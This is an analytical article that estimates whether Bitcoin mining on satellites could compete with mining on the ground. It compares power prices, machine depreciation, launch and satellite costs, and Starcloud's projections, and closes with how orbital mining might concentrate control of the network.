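At Farahani's average of five cents per kilowatt-hour, power costs $438 per kilowatt each year, which leaves an S21 XP owner $77 of the $515 in revenue. Flare gas power at two to three cents, the range Johnston cites, costs $175 to $263 a year and leaves $252 to $340.

Other sources of power can be as cheap as gas. Fortune (2022) reported that a large mine in Rockdale, Texas, paid 2.4 cents per kilowatt-hour, or $210 a year for each kilowatt of continuous use.

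These prices limit how much a satellite can gain from free sunlight. Even if power in orbit cost nothing, the satellite's owner would save $438 a year per kilowatt compared with an average miner, and at most $263 compared with one on flare gas. That saving has to cover the cost of building and launching the satellite.

Oil producers have a strong reason to keep supplying miners. In TFTC's *Center of Hash* (2025), Chris Alfano, who runs a company that installs mining equipment at oil wells, says gas in the Permian Basin of Texas and New Mexico sometimes sells for almost nothing or at a negative price. The producer still has to get rid of it to keep pumping oil without breaking the limits on flaring. Alfano's company put the income from mining at up to $13.50 per thousand cubic feet of gas, against $1 to $3 from a pipeline. Hashprice averaged about $55 that quarter, so at today's hashprice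 the same gas and machines would bring in less than $5. That is still more than the pipeline pays, but it also has to cover the cost of the generator and the machines.

Many other miners are now losing money. Aktiencheck.de's *Bitcoin-Miner Aktien* (2026) cites an estimate that the average miner needs a bitcoin price of about $62,000 to cover electricity. At the present difficulty and five cents per kilowatt-hour, that would mean the average machine uses about 22 J/TH, which is plausible for a network that still includes many older machines.

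The mining company HIVE produced 1,070 bitcoins in the quarter to September and spent $45.6 million on electricity, according to COINTURK's *Bitcoin üretimi arttı, HIVE ve MARA'nın madencilik geliri geriledi*. If the whole bill was for mining, the electricity for each bitcoin cost about $42,600, nearly as much as a bitcoin's December price.

Companies also have to pay for staff, buildings, machines and debt. TheEnergyMag's *Bitcoin Mining Q3 Look-Back and 2026 Outlook* (2025) put the median total cost among listed miners at about $44.80 per PH/s, more than twice what one PH/s now earns.

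### How machines age

A mining machine can run for years at its original speed and still earn less every year, because newer, more efficient models push up the mining difficulty. This happens even if the owner pays nothing for power.

The table compares four Bitmain machines at the December 6 hashprice.

| Machine | Released | Energy per terahash | Yearly income per kilowatt | Highest power price it can cover |
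|---|---|---|---|---|
| Antminer S9 | 2016 | 93 J/TH | $75 | 0.9 cents |
| Antminer S19K Pro | 2023 | 23 J/TH | $300 | 3.5 cents |
| Antminer S21 XP | 2024 | 13.5 J/TH | $515 | 5.9 cents |
| Antminer S21 XP+ Hyd. | 2025 | 11.0 J/TH | $630 | 7.2 cents |

The S9 was once the most common machine on the network. *Speaking to Silicon* (Angulo de Lafuente, Veselov and Goodman, 2026), a paper about other uses for old miners, gives the S9's resale price as $30 to $60. The machine draws 1.3 kilowatts, so a buyer pays $23 to $46 per kilowatt, compared with Johnston's figure of about $1,000 per kilowatt for a new machine.

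The newer generations are losing value too. CoinGeek's *BTC miners see little light ahead at the end of 2025’s tunnel* reported that Bitmain was discounting its S19 and S21 models in December 2025. HIVE has since written down the value of its equipment by $31.2 million.

The power price at which the S19 XP, a 2022 model, breaks even has fallen quickly. ITC.ua's *Хешрейт биткоина упал на рекордные 4%* cites calculations by the investment firm VanEck that put it at about 12 cents per kilowatt-hour at the end of 2024 and 7.7 cents a year later. At the machine's rated efficiency of 21.5 J/TH, it is now about 3.7 cents.

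The latest part of that decline happened because the bitcoin price has halved, not because of newer machines. Difficulty is 7 percent below its late-2025 record, so a machine that was running then now has a slightly larger share of the network. Over longer periods, improvements in chips matter more. From the S9 to the S21 XP+ Hyd., energy per terahash fell by about 21 percent a year. If miners' total income and power use stayed constant while their machines improved at that rate, an old machine's income would fall by about a fifth each year.

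The next halving, expected in April 2028, will also cut the subsidy from 3.125 to 1.5625 bitcoins. Fees are too small to make up much of the difference. Some miners would switch off their machines, so difficulty would probably fall and offset part of the loss for the rest.

### How much longer free power keeps a machine useful

Free power does keep an old machine running for longer. Yaish and Zohar (2020), in *Correct Cryptocurrency ASIC Pricing*, offer a way to work out what that is worth. They treat a mining machine as a series of options. In each period, the owner can either pay for electricity and receive coins or switch the machine off and pay nothing. The period is therefore worth

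the larger of (share of network × reward × bitcoin price − electricity cost) and zero.

Yaish and Zohar give an example in which a bitcoin costs $400 today and will cost either $200 or $800 tomorrow. A machine can produce one bitcoin tomorrow using $250 of electricity, so the owner will run it only if the price doubles. They calculate that this opportunity is worth about $183 today. If the electricity were free, the machine would deliver a bitcoin in either case, and the opportunity would be worth $400, the same as owning a bitcoin. Free power therefore adds about $217, which is less than the $250 power bill because a miner who pays for power can avoid the bill when mining isn't worth it.

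The same reasoning applies to a satellite. Suppose it starts mining in April 2027, a year before the halving, with machines like the S21 XP. Suppose also that the bitcoin price stays at $43,700 and that better machines elsewhere cut the satellite's income by a fifth each year. The table shows the income left from one kilowatt after paying for power.

| Year | Free power | Power at 2 cents | Power at 5 cents |
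|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $515 | $340 | $77 |
| 2 (after the halving) | $205 | $30 | Off |
| 3 | $165 | Off | Off |
| 4 | $130 | Off | Off |
| 5 | $105 | Off | Off |
| **Total** | **$1,120** | **$370** | **$77** |

Free power extends the machine's working life from one or two years to five, but the last three years bring in a total of only $400. The chips would take almost four years to earn back their $1,000 purchase price, and the owner would still have to recover the cost of the satellite and the launch.

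If difficulty instead stayed at its current level, the five-year totals would be about $1,550 with free power and $675 with power at two cents. A higher bitcoin price would help more, although miners on the ground would also earn more and buy more machines. Standard Chartered still predicts a price of $250,000 for 2030. After the halving, a machine would earn about as much per terahash at that price as it would at $125,000 today, if difficulty had not risen.

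Slow payback is also a problem on the ground. In December 2025, when hashprice was nearly twice its present level, TheEnergyMag's *Miner Weekly* (2025) estimated that the newest machines would take more than 1,000 days to pay for themselves, longer than the roughly 850 days then left before the halving.

On the ground, owners can replace old mining machines. COINTURK puts the newest models at 9 to 12 J/TH, and an owner who swaps an S21 XP for one of them can use the same building and power connection. Nobody can make that swap on a satellite, so its panels would keep powering chips that earn less and less per kilowatt. This supports Johnston's concession that ASICs go out of date faster than GPUs. An older GPU can be used for less demanding work, but an old mining chip always competes directly with the newest model.

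### Miners who have turned to AI

Many mining companies have found that AI pays better than mining for the use of their power. Protos' *Can the pivot to AI save crypto miners?* lists five that have moved away from mining: Applied Digital, Core Scientific, TeraWulf, Ionic Digital and Keel Infrastructure, formerly Bitfarms. Core Scientific expects to stop hosting other companies' miners by the end of 2026. Protos also lists IREN, Hut 8, Riot and Bitdeer as having begun to move. HIVE and MARA are building AI capacity while they continue to mine.

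Crusoe, a Starcloud-2 customer, made the same move earlier. It started by mining Bitcoin with flare gas, then sold that business to the Bitcoin company NYDIG, as co-founder Cully Cavness recounts in MCJ's *Crusoe’s Big Bet on AI Infrastructure and Energy* (2025).

Riot has agreed to rent 910 megawatts of computing capacity in Corsicana, Texas, to an AI lab for about $28 billion over 15 years, according to *Bitcoin-Miner Aktien*. That is about $2,050 per kilowatt per year. Hut 8 is leasing out 245 megawatts for $7 billion over 15 years, Frances reports in *Bitcoin News Today*, or about $1,900 per kilowatt per year. Tenants in such deals normally bring their own GPUs and pay for the electricity, so these figures are comparable to the $77 per kilowatt per year that an average miner has left after the power bill.

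AI sites cost $8,000 to $15,000 per kilowatt to build, compared with $700 to $1,000 for a mining site, according to estimates by the investment firm CoinShares that Frances cites. Annual rent of $2,000 per kilowatt therefore returns 13 to 25 percent of an AI site's building cost. A miner who also spent $1,000 per kilowatt on machines would have made about 30 percent a year at October's hashprice and would make about 4 percent now. Mining can briefly return more on the money invested than an AI site, but a miner's income can halve in six weeks and isn't protected by a 15-year contract like the AI landlord's.

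A company that owns the GPUs, as Starcloud does, needs a much higher income than a landlord. At Johnston's price of $30,000 per kilowatt, GPUs that last five years must earn $6,000 per kilowatt each year just to cover their purchase. That is about 68 cents for each kilowatt-hour they use, while mining pays 5.9 cents. Mining on Starcloud-2 therefore makes sense only with power that the GPUs would leave unused.

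CoinShares expects competition from AI to push mining toward cheaper, intermittent power. MARA already runs small sites in containers, of about 10 megawatts each, that can use such power. A satellite in a dawn-dusk orbit has nearly continuous power, which AI customers will pay for but miners don't need.

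## What cost estimates say about mining in orbit

Free sunlight can save an orbital miner at most what a miner on the ground pays for electricity. For a satellite with the same power per kilogram as Starcloud-3, the company's planned third model, five years of that saving would cover a launch at about $150 per kilogram, with nothing left for the satellite itself. SpaceX currently charges small-satellite customers $7,000 per kilogram.

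### Cheap chips on expensive satellites

Johnston's case for mining starts with the price of chips. In an interview that Tom's Hardware quoted, he said that an Nvidia B200 that draws a kilowatt costs about $30,000, while a kilowatt of ASICs costs about $1,000. Independent figures for GPUs are similar. *To Boldly Go* (Nishball, Myana and Holbrook, 2026), a cost model from the research firm SemiAnalysis, puts the computing equipment for a 30.5-kilowatt cluster at about $970,000, or $32,000 per kilowatt. Forethought uses $25,600 per kilowatt.

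Because ASICs are cheaper than GPUs, a miner using them loses less if the rocket explodes or the satellite fails. Starcloud-3 is supposed to supply 200 kilowatts and weigh three tonnes. Filling it with GPUs would cost $6 million, and filling it with ASICs would cost $200,000. At $500 per kilogram, the launch would cost another $1.5 million. A failure would therefore lose the miner $7.5 million with GPUs or $1.7 million with ASICs, plus the cost of the satellite itself.

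But cheap chips don't guarantee a better return, because a kilowatt of ASICs needs the same solar panels, about the same radiator and the same launch as a kilowatt of GPUs. Nishball and colleagues estimate that an AI data center on Earth has to earn $2.37 per GPU-hour to cover its costs, which is about $10,900 per kilowatt per year. Suppose GPUs in orbit earn that much and ASICs earn the $515 that mining paid in early December:

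| Per kilowatt | GPUs | ASICs |
|---|---|---|
| Chips | $30,000 | $1,000 |
| Launch of 15 kg at $500 per kg | $7,500 | $7,500 |
| Total, without the satellite | $37,500 | $8,500 |
| Income in the first year | $10,900 | $515 |
| Income per dollar spent | 29 cents | 6 cents |

ASICs bring in 52 cents of income per dollar spent on chips, compared with 36 cents for GPUs. Once the satellite and its launch are included, ASICs would keep that lead only if those two together cost less than about $440 per kilowatt.

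### What a launch costs

SpaceX's *Smallsat Rideshare Program* charges $350,000 to launch up to 50 kilograms to a sun-synchronous orbit, and $7,000 for each additional kilogram. At those rates, launching the 450-kilogram Starcloud-2 would cost about $3.15 million, or $394,000 for each of its 8 kilowatts, although SpaceX may quote a different price for a satellite of that size. If the satellite used all its power for mining, it would earn roughly $9,000 in five years, assuming a constant bitcoin price, the 2028 halving and steady improvement in rival machines.

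Rideshare prices have been rising. SpaceX previously charged $300,000 for the first 50 kilograms and $6,000 for each additional kilogram. New Space Economy, a trade site, reports a price of $325,000 between that rate and the current one.

Customers who can fill a whole rocket pay less per kilogram. A Falcon 9 launch cost about $74 million in early 2026, according to New Space Economy. At the rocket's maximum payload of 22,800 kilograms, that is about $3,250 per kilogram, but customers rarely use the full capacity. Qubit's *Amikor eljön az ideje, hogy a világűrbe telepítsük az adatközpontokat* (2026), a Hungarian analysis, gives about $1,500 per kilogram for the larger Falcon Heavy, currently the cheapest option.

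Most forecasts of much lower launch prices depend on SpaceX's Starship. SpaceX discards the upper stage of its Falcon rockets on every flight but wants to reuse both stages of Starship. Forethought estimates that a Starship launch would cost SpaceX about $228 per kilogram if each booster flew ten times but each upper stage only once. The cost would fall to $93 if both stages flew ten times and $51 if both flew 25 times. Qubit calculates $115 per kilogram for an early version that flies 20 times and about $20 for a mature one.

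These figures are SpaceX's own costs, but Starcloud would have to pay a price that includes SpaceX's profit. Agüera y Arcas and colleagues cite estimates that SpaceX's profit margin is as high as 75 percent. At that margin, a launch that costs SpaceX $60 per kilogram would cost a customer $240, and Forethought's $93 would become about $370. Competition could lower the margin, but Johnston told MCJ that Starcloud would always have higher costs than SpaceX because it has to buy its launches.

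Starship also has to work first. By August 2026 SpaceX had reflown a booster but not an upper stage, and it planned to retire Falcon 9 in 2028. Johnston said at the time that securing launch capacity had become one of Starcloud's biggest costs, according to The Next Web. He expects commercial customers to get access to Starship in 2028 or 2029.

### Luxor's estimate

The most detailed published estimate for mining in orbit comes from Farahani at Luxor. Luxor sells pool membership, software and hardware trading services to miners, so it would benefit if mining spread to orbit. Farahani nevertheless concludes that mining there is much more expensive today than mining on Earth.

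He estimates the cost of one exahash per second (EH/s), or a million TH/s. That takes about 3,700 air-cooled Antminer S21 XP machines, which together weigh 69 tonnes. Liquid-cooled machines with the same total hash rate would weigh 27 tonnes. He assumes 50 tonnes of mining hardware and doubles that to account for the rest of the satellites. Launching 100 tonnes at $1,500 to $3,000 per kilogram would cost $150 million to $300 million, while the same hash rate on Earth costs $40 million to $65 million, including buildings and machines.

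Farahani's figure for Earth looks high. At 13.5 J/TH, one EH/s uses 13.5 megawatts, so his figure works out to $3,000 to $4,800 per kilowatt. CoinShares estimates $700 to $1,000 per kilowatt for a mining site. Adding $1,000 per kilowatt for machines would bring the total for one EH/s to between $23 million and $27 million.

The satellite mass of 100 tonnes looks low. Farahani writes that panels, radiators and other equipment typically add 1.5 to 3 times the mass of the mining hardware. With 50 tonnes of miners, the total would be 125 to 200 tonnes. The size of the panels and radiators depends on how much power they have to handle, so power is a better guide to a satellite's mass than the weight of its miners.

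| Satellite or estimate | Mass per kilowatt | Mass for 1 EH/s |
|---|---|---|
| Farahani | 7.4 kg | 100 tonnes |
| Starcloud-3 (planned) | 15 kg | 200 tonnes |
| SpaceX AI1 (planned), at average power | 18 kg | 240 tonnes |
| Turyshev | 34 to 59 kg | 460 to 800 tonnes |
| Starcloud-2 | 56 kg | 760 tonnes |

Slava Turyshev, a physicist at NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory, has estimated how much orbital data centers would weigh. According to Universe Today's *The Physics Wall Facing Orbital AI Data Centers*, the solar panels and radiators together weigh about 30 tonnes per megawatt, and Turyshev then adds structural beams, thrusters and radiation shielding. Starcloud-3 would have to weigh less than half as much per megawatt as Turyshev's lightest case.

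Farahani also puts the full cost of power in orbit at under one cent per kilowatt-hour. Such a satellite is likely to last about five years, and a one-kilowatt load running continuously for that long uses 43,800 kilowatt-hours. At one cent each, that comes to $438 to cover the panels and their launch. But launching even Farahani's light satellite at $1,500 per kilogram costs about $11,100 per kilowatt, or 25 cents per kilowatt-hour. His figure makes sense as the cost of running a satellite already in orbit, but not as the full cost of power at today's launch prices.

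Starcloud's own projections are higher than Farahani's. Johnston told MCJ that the company would sell power to Crusoe for three cents per kilowatt-hour in the 2030s, and that this price would easily cover building and launching the satellites. The Next Web reports a projected price of about five cents for Starcloud-3 if launches cost $500 per kilogram. At $500 per kilogram, launching the satellite would cost $7,500 per kilowatt, or 17 cents per kilowatt-hour over five years. The satellite would have to run for 17 years for five cents per kilowatt-hour to cover the launch alone.

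### What the break-even prices compare

Published estimates of the launch price at which orbit becomes competitive range from $50 to $500 per kilogram. They differ partly because they compare orbit with different things on the ground.

| Source | Launch price per kg | Point of comparison on Earth |
|---|---|---|
| Johnston | $500 | A new data center and its power supply |
| Forethought | $250 | Off-grid solar power with backup |
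| Agüera y Arcas and colleagues | $200 | A data center's power bill, against launch costs only |
| Forethought | $100 | A complete AI data center |
| Forethought | $50 | The cheapest new source of power |

Johnston told MCJ that a solar-powered data center on Earth needs land, batteries and eight times as many solar cells as one in orbit. In orbit, the main extra cost is the launch. In McKinsey's *The case for data centers in space*, he says infrastructure in orbit could cost less than $5 million per megawatt, compared with $12 million to $15 million for a data center in the United States. If the $5 million leaves out the launch, launching a 15-tonne satellite system at $500 per kilogram would add $7.5 million, bringing the total to $12.5 million, about the same as a data center in the United States.

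So Johnston's break-even price is plausible for AI if Starcloud can meet its targets for cost and mass, but it is far too high for mining. A mining site costs only $700,000 to $1 million per megawatt, partly because miners don't need the batteries and backup generators that keep AI customers online. At $500 per kilogram, the launch alone would cost at least seven times as much as the mining site.

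Agüera y Arcas and colleagues estimate only the cost of launching a satellite, not of building it. They use a Starlink satellite that weighs 575 kilograms and generates about 28 kilowatts. At a launch price of $200 per kilogram and a five-year life, the launch costs $810 per kilowatt per year, which is comparable to the $570 to $3,000 that American data centers spend on power. But an average miner spends only $438 per kilowatt per year, and the launch price would have to fall to about $108 per kilogram to match that.

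The team thinks the price could fall to $200 by around 2035 if the past trend continues. SpaceX's prices have fallen by about 20 percent each time the total mass it has launched has doubled. At that rate, getting from $1,800 to $200 would take almost ten more doublings, or about 1,800 Starship flights. With 70 percent less mass launched, the price would be about $300.

Forethought's lowest estimate, the most relevant to mining, is that solar power in orbit would cost 2.5 to 4.5 cents per kilowatt-hour, including the panels, if launches cost $50 per kilogram. That would be less than the five cents the average miner pays, but not necessarily less than the two to three cents that miners pay for power from flare gas.

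### How much free sunlight is worth

Over five years, free power saves an orbital miner at most $2,190 per kilowatt compared with a miner who pays five cents per kilowatt-hour. At 15 kilograms per kilowatt,

$2,190 ÷ 15 = $146 per kilogram.

At any higher launch price, putting the satellite in orbit costs more than it saves on power. The table repeats the calculation for cheaper power on the ground and for Farahani's lighter satellite. The last two columns also credit the orbital miner with $1,000 per kilowatt for not building a site on Earth.

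| Ground power per kWh | Break-even at 15 kg | Break-even at 7.4 kg | At 15 kg, with site credit | At 7.4 kg, with site credit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 cents | $146 | $296 | $213 | $431 |
| 3 cents (flare gas) | $88 | $177 | $154 | $312 |
| 2 cents (flare gas) | $58 | $118 | $125 | $253 |

These prices rest on assumptions that favor orbit, namely constant sunlight, panels that don't wear out and no failures. The site credit is also high, since a building and its power connection can outlast several satellites. With Turyshev's heavier satellites, the first figure in the table would fall from $146 to between $37 and $64.

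The comparison is worse for orbit when the timing of payments is included, because a miner on the ground pays for power month by month, while the owner of a satellite pays for the launch before earning anything. Nishball and colleagues assume that investors in early orbital projects would want a return of 15 percent a year. At that rate, saving $438 a year for five years is worth about $1,470 on launch day, which lowers the break-even launch price from $146 to $98 per kilogram.

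The miner on the ground can also switch off when power costs more than mining pays. In the five-year example with the 2028 halving, free power raised a kilowatt's earnings from $77 to $1,120. That $1,043 gain would cover launch costs of only $70 per kilogram. The gain over two-cent power would cover $50 per kilogram.

A satellite can outperform miners on the ground and still lose money. Of the $1,120 in income, the chips cost $1,000. The remaining $120 would cover a launch at $8 per kilogram, with nothing left for the satellite itself. That is less than the roughly $10 per kilogram that Forethought estimates for Starship's fuel and ground operations alone. If the bitcoin price doubled and nothing else changed, the owner could afford a launch at about $83 per kilogram, again with nothing left for the satellite.

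### Adding the cost of the satellite

Building the satellite could cost about as much as launching it. Nishball and colleagues estimate that building and launching a 30.5-kilowatt AI satellite in 2026 costs $3.1 million, excluding its computing equipment. The launch accounts for $1.6 million, which leaves about $1.5 million for the satellite itself, or $49,000 per kilowatt. Equivalent facilities on Earth cost $382,000 in total and last three times as long.

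Johnston's target of less than $5 million per megawatt, or $5,000 per kilowatt, would be a large improvement. But a miner in orbit saves only $3,190 per kilowatt, with $2,190 from power and $1,000 from the site. If Starcloud's satellites cost close to $5,000 per kilowatt, they couldn't compete with an average miner even if SpaceX launched them for free.

Forethought is more optimistic about orbital computing than most independent analysts. In its three orbital scenarios, everything except the chips costs between $4,700 and $22,600 per kilowatt over five years, with launch prices from $50 to $250 per kilogram. Its three AI data centers on Earth cost $11,200 to $16,900 on the same basis, so orbit is cheaper if launch prices are low enough. A mining site on Earth costs at most about $3,200, including five years of power at five cents per kilowatt-hour, so even Forethought's cheapest satellite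 would cost about 50 percent more.

*The Cost and Network Limits of Space-Based AI Compute* is also favorable to orbit on launch costs. It estimates that launching a gigawatt of AI computing at $200 per kilogram would cost $2 billion, a modest sum compared with the cost of an AI data center. For a miner, that launch cost of $2,000 per kilowatt nearly equals five years of power bills.

Other analysts expect orbit to remain expensive for AI too. *Space-Based Data Centers* (Elbert, Werlé and colleagues, 2026), a Boston Consulting Group analysis, estimates that an orbital data center costs 2.5 to 3 times as much as one on Earth over 20 years, and that it will still cost about 1.5 times as much in a decade. Mint's *SpaceX’s $2.9 trillion value is built on AI data centers* reports that the consulting firm Wood Mackenzie puts the cost of a one-gigawatt orbital data center at $170 billion, three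 times the cost on Earth, with about $100 billion going to satellites and launches. The firm thinks a 70 percent fall in launch costs could make orbit competitive.

Nishball and colleagues expect computing in orbit to cost the same as computing on Earth in about 2040. In a more favorable scenario, which they name after Elon Musk, companies struggle to build enough data centers on Earth, and costs in orbit come close to those on Earth by the early 2030s. AI companies might then pay extra for computing in orbit because they couldn't get it elsewhere. Elbert and colleagues also expect some customers to pay extra, such as governments that don't want sensitive data to cross a border.

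Neither argument helps miners, because pools pay no premium for shares from space and Bitcoin can keep producing blocks with fewer machines. *Orbital Data Centers* (2026) concludes that orbital computing for customers on the ground can compete only if a satellite costs no more than a few hundred to a few thousand dollars per kilogram to build and launch. For mining at 15 kilograms per kilowatt, the combined limit is about $213 per kilogram, even with the site credit.

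Replacing old chips in orbit could benefit mining more than AI. Universe Today's *Can Orbital AI Data Centers Ever Beat Earth on Price?* reports Turyshev's estimate that keeping the solar panels and sending up new computers would cut the mass to launch by 43 percent, but the cost of AI computing by only 10 percent, because the new chips are expensive. New mining chips are cheap, so a miner would save a larger share of the total. Replacing chips would require robots that can service satellites, which Elbert and colleagues expect to be at least ten years away.

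### Mining with leftover power

The best argument for mining in orbit is that it could avoid most of these costs. Farahani suggests that if AI customers have already paid for the satellite, mining chips could use whatever power the GPUs leave idle. The owner would then have to recover only the cost of buying and launching the mining chips.

Bitmain's liquid-cooled machine weighs about 2.3 kilograms per kilowatt. If Starcloud could cut that by 80 percent, as it did with its H100 hardware, the machine would weigh about half a kilogram per kilowatt.

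| Launch price per kg | Cost per kilowatt of ASICs as sold | Cost after removing 80% of the mass |
|---|---|---|
| $7,000 | $17,100 | $4,500 |
| $1,500 | $4,450 | $1,750 |
| $500 | $2,150 | $1,250 |
| $100 | $1,230 | $1,050 |

Running continuously, the ASICs would earn about $1,120 in five years. At today's rideshare launch price, they would lose most of the money spent on them. With launches at $100 per kilogram and lighter hardware, they could just about pay for themselves.

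But chips that use leftover power do not run all the time. Nishball and colleagues assume that an AI data center on Earth uses 80 percent of its power on average. If ASICs ran on the other 20 percent and were idle the rest of the time, they would earn about $224 in five years, less than a quarter of their purchase price. A part-time miner on the ground can reduce this problem by buying old machines for almost nothing, but this works less well in orbit because an old machine costs as much to launch as a new one of the same weight.

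The idle GPUs could also use the power themselves. At $515 a year, mining earns about 11 cents from the electricity that one GPU and its supporting equipment use in an hour. Nishball and colleagues estimate that a GPU-hour on Earth costs $2.37, more than 20 times as much. A satellite operator could offer spare GPU time at a 90 percent discount and still earn more than by mining, without launching any extra chips. The spare time would suit jobs that can wait, such as translating documents or generating video overnight. Elbert and colleagues expect AI work that can tolerate delays to make up 40 to 45 percent of the market by 2030. Mining would make sense only when too few customers wanted GPU time even at those prices.

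Failed GPUs would leave little spare power for mining. Forethought assumes that an orbital data center loses 9 percent of its computing capacity each year because nobody can replace failed chips, but its cheap solar cells lose output almost as fast.

A better opportunity comes at the start of a satellite's life. Johnston told McKinsey that Starcloud would fit more solar panels than it needs at first, to allow for wear. If the panels lose 8 percent of their output a year, they must start at about 12 kilowatts to still supply 8 after five years. The surplus could run a kilowatt of ASICs continuously for about three and a half years, and then part-time. The ASICs would earn about $1,040 over five years, most of it early, while the chips were still competitive.

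Mining revenue would almost cover the cost of lightened ASICs at a launch price of $100 per kilogram. If the bitcoin price were twice as high, the ASICs could make a profit even at $1,500 per kilogram, provided the satellite could handle the extra heat. A radiator built for 8 kilowatts would have to run about 8°C hotter to shed a ninth kilowatt, or the operator would have to launch a larger radiator.

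## What it would take to move all Bitcoin mining to space

Mining with leftover power would use only a small part of a satellite's output. Johnston, however, says that Bitcoin mining uses about 20 gigawatts and that "all of this will be done in space." That would take about 100,000 satellites like the planned Starcloud-3. About 15,000 active satellites are now in low orbit, according to *SWF Filing* (2026), Secure World Foundation's response to Starcloud's license application.

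### The 20 gigawatts

Nobody can measure mining's power use directly, because miners don't have to report it. According to its *Methodology*, the Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance estimates power use from a list of real machines, assuming that miners run only the profitable ones.

One gigawatt of continuous power equals 8.76 terawatt-hours (TWh) a year. Preliminary Cambridge figures in The Energy Mag's *Bitcoin Power Use Jumps 38% with Greener Energy Mix* (2026) put Bitcoin's electricity use in December 2025 at an annual rate of 190 TWh, or 21.7 gigawatts, up from 15.8 gigawatts in June 2024. Other estimates are lower: 21shares' *Myth* cites 151 TWh from Cambridge's daily index, or about 17 gigawatts, and Khaleej Times' *How much power does bitcoin really use?* (2026) reports an estimate of 128 TWh, or 14.6 gigawatts.

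The hash rate provides another check on Johnston's figure of 20 gigawatts. If the network runs at 1.04 ZH/s on that much power, its machines average 19.2 J/TH, which is plausible for a mix of old and new models. The figure is therefore reasonable, though toward the high end.

New chips at 11 J/TH could match today's hash rate with only 11.4 gigawatts, spread across 57,000 satellites. But miners tend to respond to better chips by running more of them. Cambridge found that power use rose by 38 percent in 18 months even as machines improved, so 20 gigawatts is a reasonable amount to plan for.

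### Satellites and rockets

A fleet of 100,000 three-tonne, 200-kilowatt satellites would weigh 300,000 tonnes. If a Starship carried 50 of them, launching the fleet would take 2,000 flights. If each satellite lasted five years, the owners would have to replace 20,000 a year, which would take 400 flights a year for as long as mining stayed in orbit.

Starcloud's planned 88,000 satellites would supply 20 gigawatts of computing, about what all of today's mining would need, so taking over that mining would leave nothing for AI. The company had 25 employees in August. According to The Next Web, Johnston wants to build 100 satellites a week. That rate would sustain a fleet of 26,000 satellites, which would supply 5.2 gigawatts.

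The table shows how long 2,000 flights would take at different rates.

| Launch rate | Flights per year | Time for 2,000 flights |
|---|---|---|
| SpaceX's record, all on Falcon 9 (2025) | 165 | 12 years |
| Starship launches under US environmental review | 144 | 14 years |
| Rate needed to replace the fleet every five years | 400 | 5 years |
| Musk's target for Starship by 2030 | About 11,000 | 10 weeks |

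*The heart of Starmind* (Wall, 2026) gives the record and Musk's target of 30 launches a day. The figure of 144 is the sum of the maximums in two reviews described in Tesla Mag's *Starship vol 16* (2026). US aviation regulators have finished studying up to 44 launches a year from Florida, though this doesn't guarantee a launch license, and are still studying up to 100 from Texas.

Starship is still a test vehicle. On November 13, 2026, its fifteenth flight became only the second to put an upper stage into orbit, according to IBTimes Australia's *SpaceX Catches Starship With Chopsticks for First Time After 14 Orbits*. The next day, SpaceX used its launch tower's arms to catch a returning upper stage for the first time. SpaceX lost the booster, which appears to have cut its return burn short because of a low-fuel alarm. The next flight could come on December 16 but may slip into 2027, according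 to TuttoTech's *Starship Flight 16 potrebbe arrivare il 16 dicembre* (2026). SpaceX has not yet flown any upper stage twice.

The November flight released 26 Starlink V3 satellites. Forethought gives 50.4 kilowatts of solar panels per satellite, or 1.3 megawatts for the whole flight. To move all mining to space in 2,000 flights, each would need to carry fifty Starcloud-3 satellites with a total of 10 megawatts, nearly eight times as much power as Starship has yet delivered in one launch.

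### How Bitcoin would respond

If orbital miners launch enough machines to double the network's hash rate, the difficulty doubles at the next reset, which halves the income from each machine. A miner on the ground with a 13.5 J/TH machine can then pay at most 2.9 cents per kilowatt-hour for power without losing money, so miners who pay five cents switch off. Difficulty then falls somewhat, and income recovers for those still mining. The satellites keep running because their power is free.

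The last miners on Earth would be those with the cheapest power. A miner paying two cents per kilowatt-hour would switch off the same machine only if competition from orbit pushed its income down to $175 per kilowatt per year. At December's bitcoin price, that would take a hash rate of about 3.06 ZH/s, three times today's. Producing it in orbit at 13.5 J/TH would take 41 gigawatts, or more than 200,000 satellites. Each kilowatt in orbit would also earn $175 a year, or $875 in five years, less than the $1,000 its chips cost.

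Orbital miners could also displace mines on the ground gradually, as the machines there wear out. Owners will replace those machines only if mining revenue covers the cost of new ones as well as operating costs. For orbital miners to take over this way, satellites would need lower total costs than a mine with two-cent power, which means building and launching them for no more than about $125 per kilogram.

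Some power on the ground is cheaper still. 21shares, which sells cryptocurrency funds, cites a Cambridge finding that 26 percent of mining runs off-grid, and estimates that about 40 percent of mining's electricity would otherwise go to waste. The firm's business is a reason for caution about the 40 percent estimate. But the owner of a remote dam or gas well with no other buyer for the power can lower the price to keep a miner as a customer.

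Mining revenue also limits how many satellites miners could pay for. At about $43,700 per bitcoin, the network pays miners around $7.2 billion a year. At a launch price of $500 per kilogram, launch and chips together cost $8,500 per kilowatt, or $1,700 a year over five years. Even if every miner on Earth quit, the network's entire payout would cover launch and chips for only about 4.2 gigawatts in orbit, with nothing left to build the satellites. The 2028 halving would cut that to 2.1 gigawatts unless the bitcoin price or fees rose.

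The outcome therefore depends on costs in both places:

- No mining moves, apart from experiments, if satellites cost more than the power and buildings they replace and their owners can sell any spare power for AI.
- Some mining moves if satellites become cheaper than an average mine, or if AI satellites have power that nobody else wants. If a 20-gigawatt AI constellation used a fifth of its power for mining, it would add 0.3 ZH/s and have about 22 percent of the enlarged network.
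- All mining moves only if satellites beat even mines with free power, or if something on the ground closes those mines, such as bans in every country.

Johnston's prediction will come true only if the last of these outcomes happens. That is very unlikely, because anyone with a machine and an internet connection can mine, including people who don't mind losing money.

### Who would control the network

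Bitcoin's computers follow the valid chain with the most work behind it. A miner with more than half of the hash rate can outpace everyone else, so it could reverse its own recent payments, ignore other miners' blocks or keep chosen transactions out of the ledger. It couldn't spend other people's coins or create extra ones, because the other computers would reject any block that did either.

With less than half, an attacker needs luck. Nakamoto showed that an attacker with a fraction q of the hash rate who starts z blocks behind will eventually catch up with probability

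(q ÷ (1 − q))^z.

Miners who are six blocks behind have about a 0.0002 percent chance of catching up if they control 10 percent of the hash rate, a 0.6 percent chance if they control 30 percent, and a 30 percent chance if they control 45 percent.

An orbital industry could quickly supply more than half of Bitcoin's hashrate. Twenty gigawatts at 13.5 J/TH would produce 1.48 ZH/s, or 59 percent of the network's total, even if every miner on Earth kept running. One or two companies might run all the orbital mining. SpaceX could launch the satellites, relay their data and operate a fleet of its own. A government that licenses one of these companies could order it to block certain payments.

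Mining is already concentrated, which weakens this objection. A few large pools build most blocks, and Bitmain has long dominated the supply of machines. In theory, a big pool could censor transactions now, and a manufacturer could hide a remote off switch in its software.

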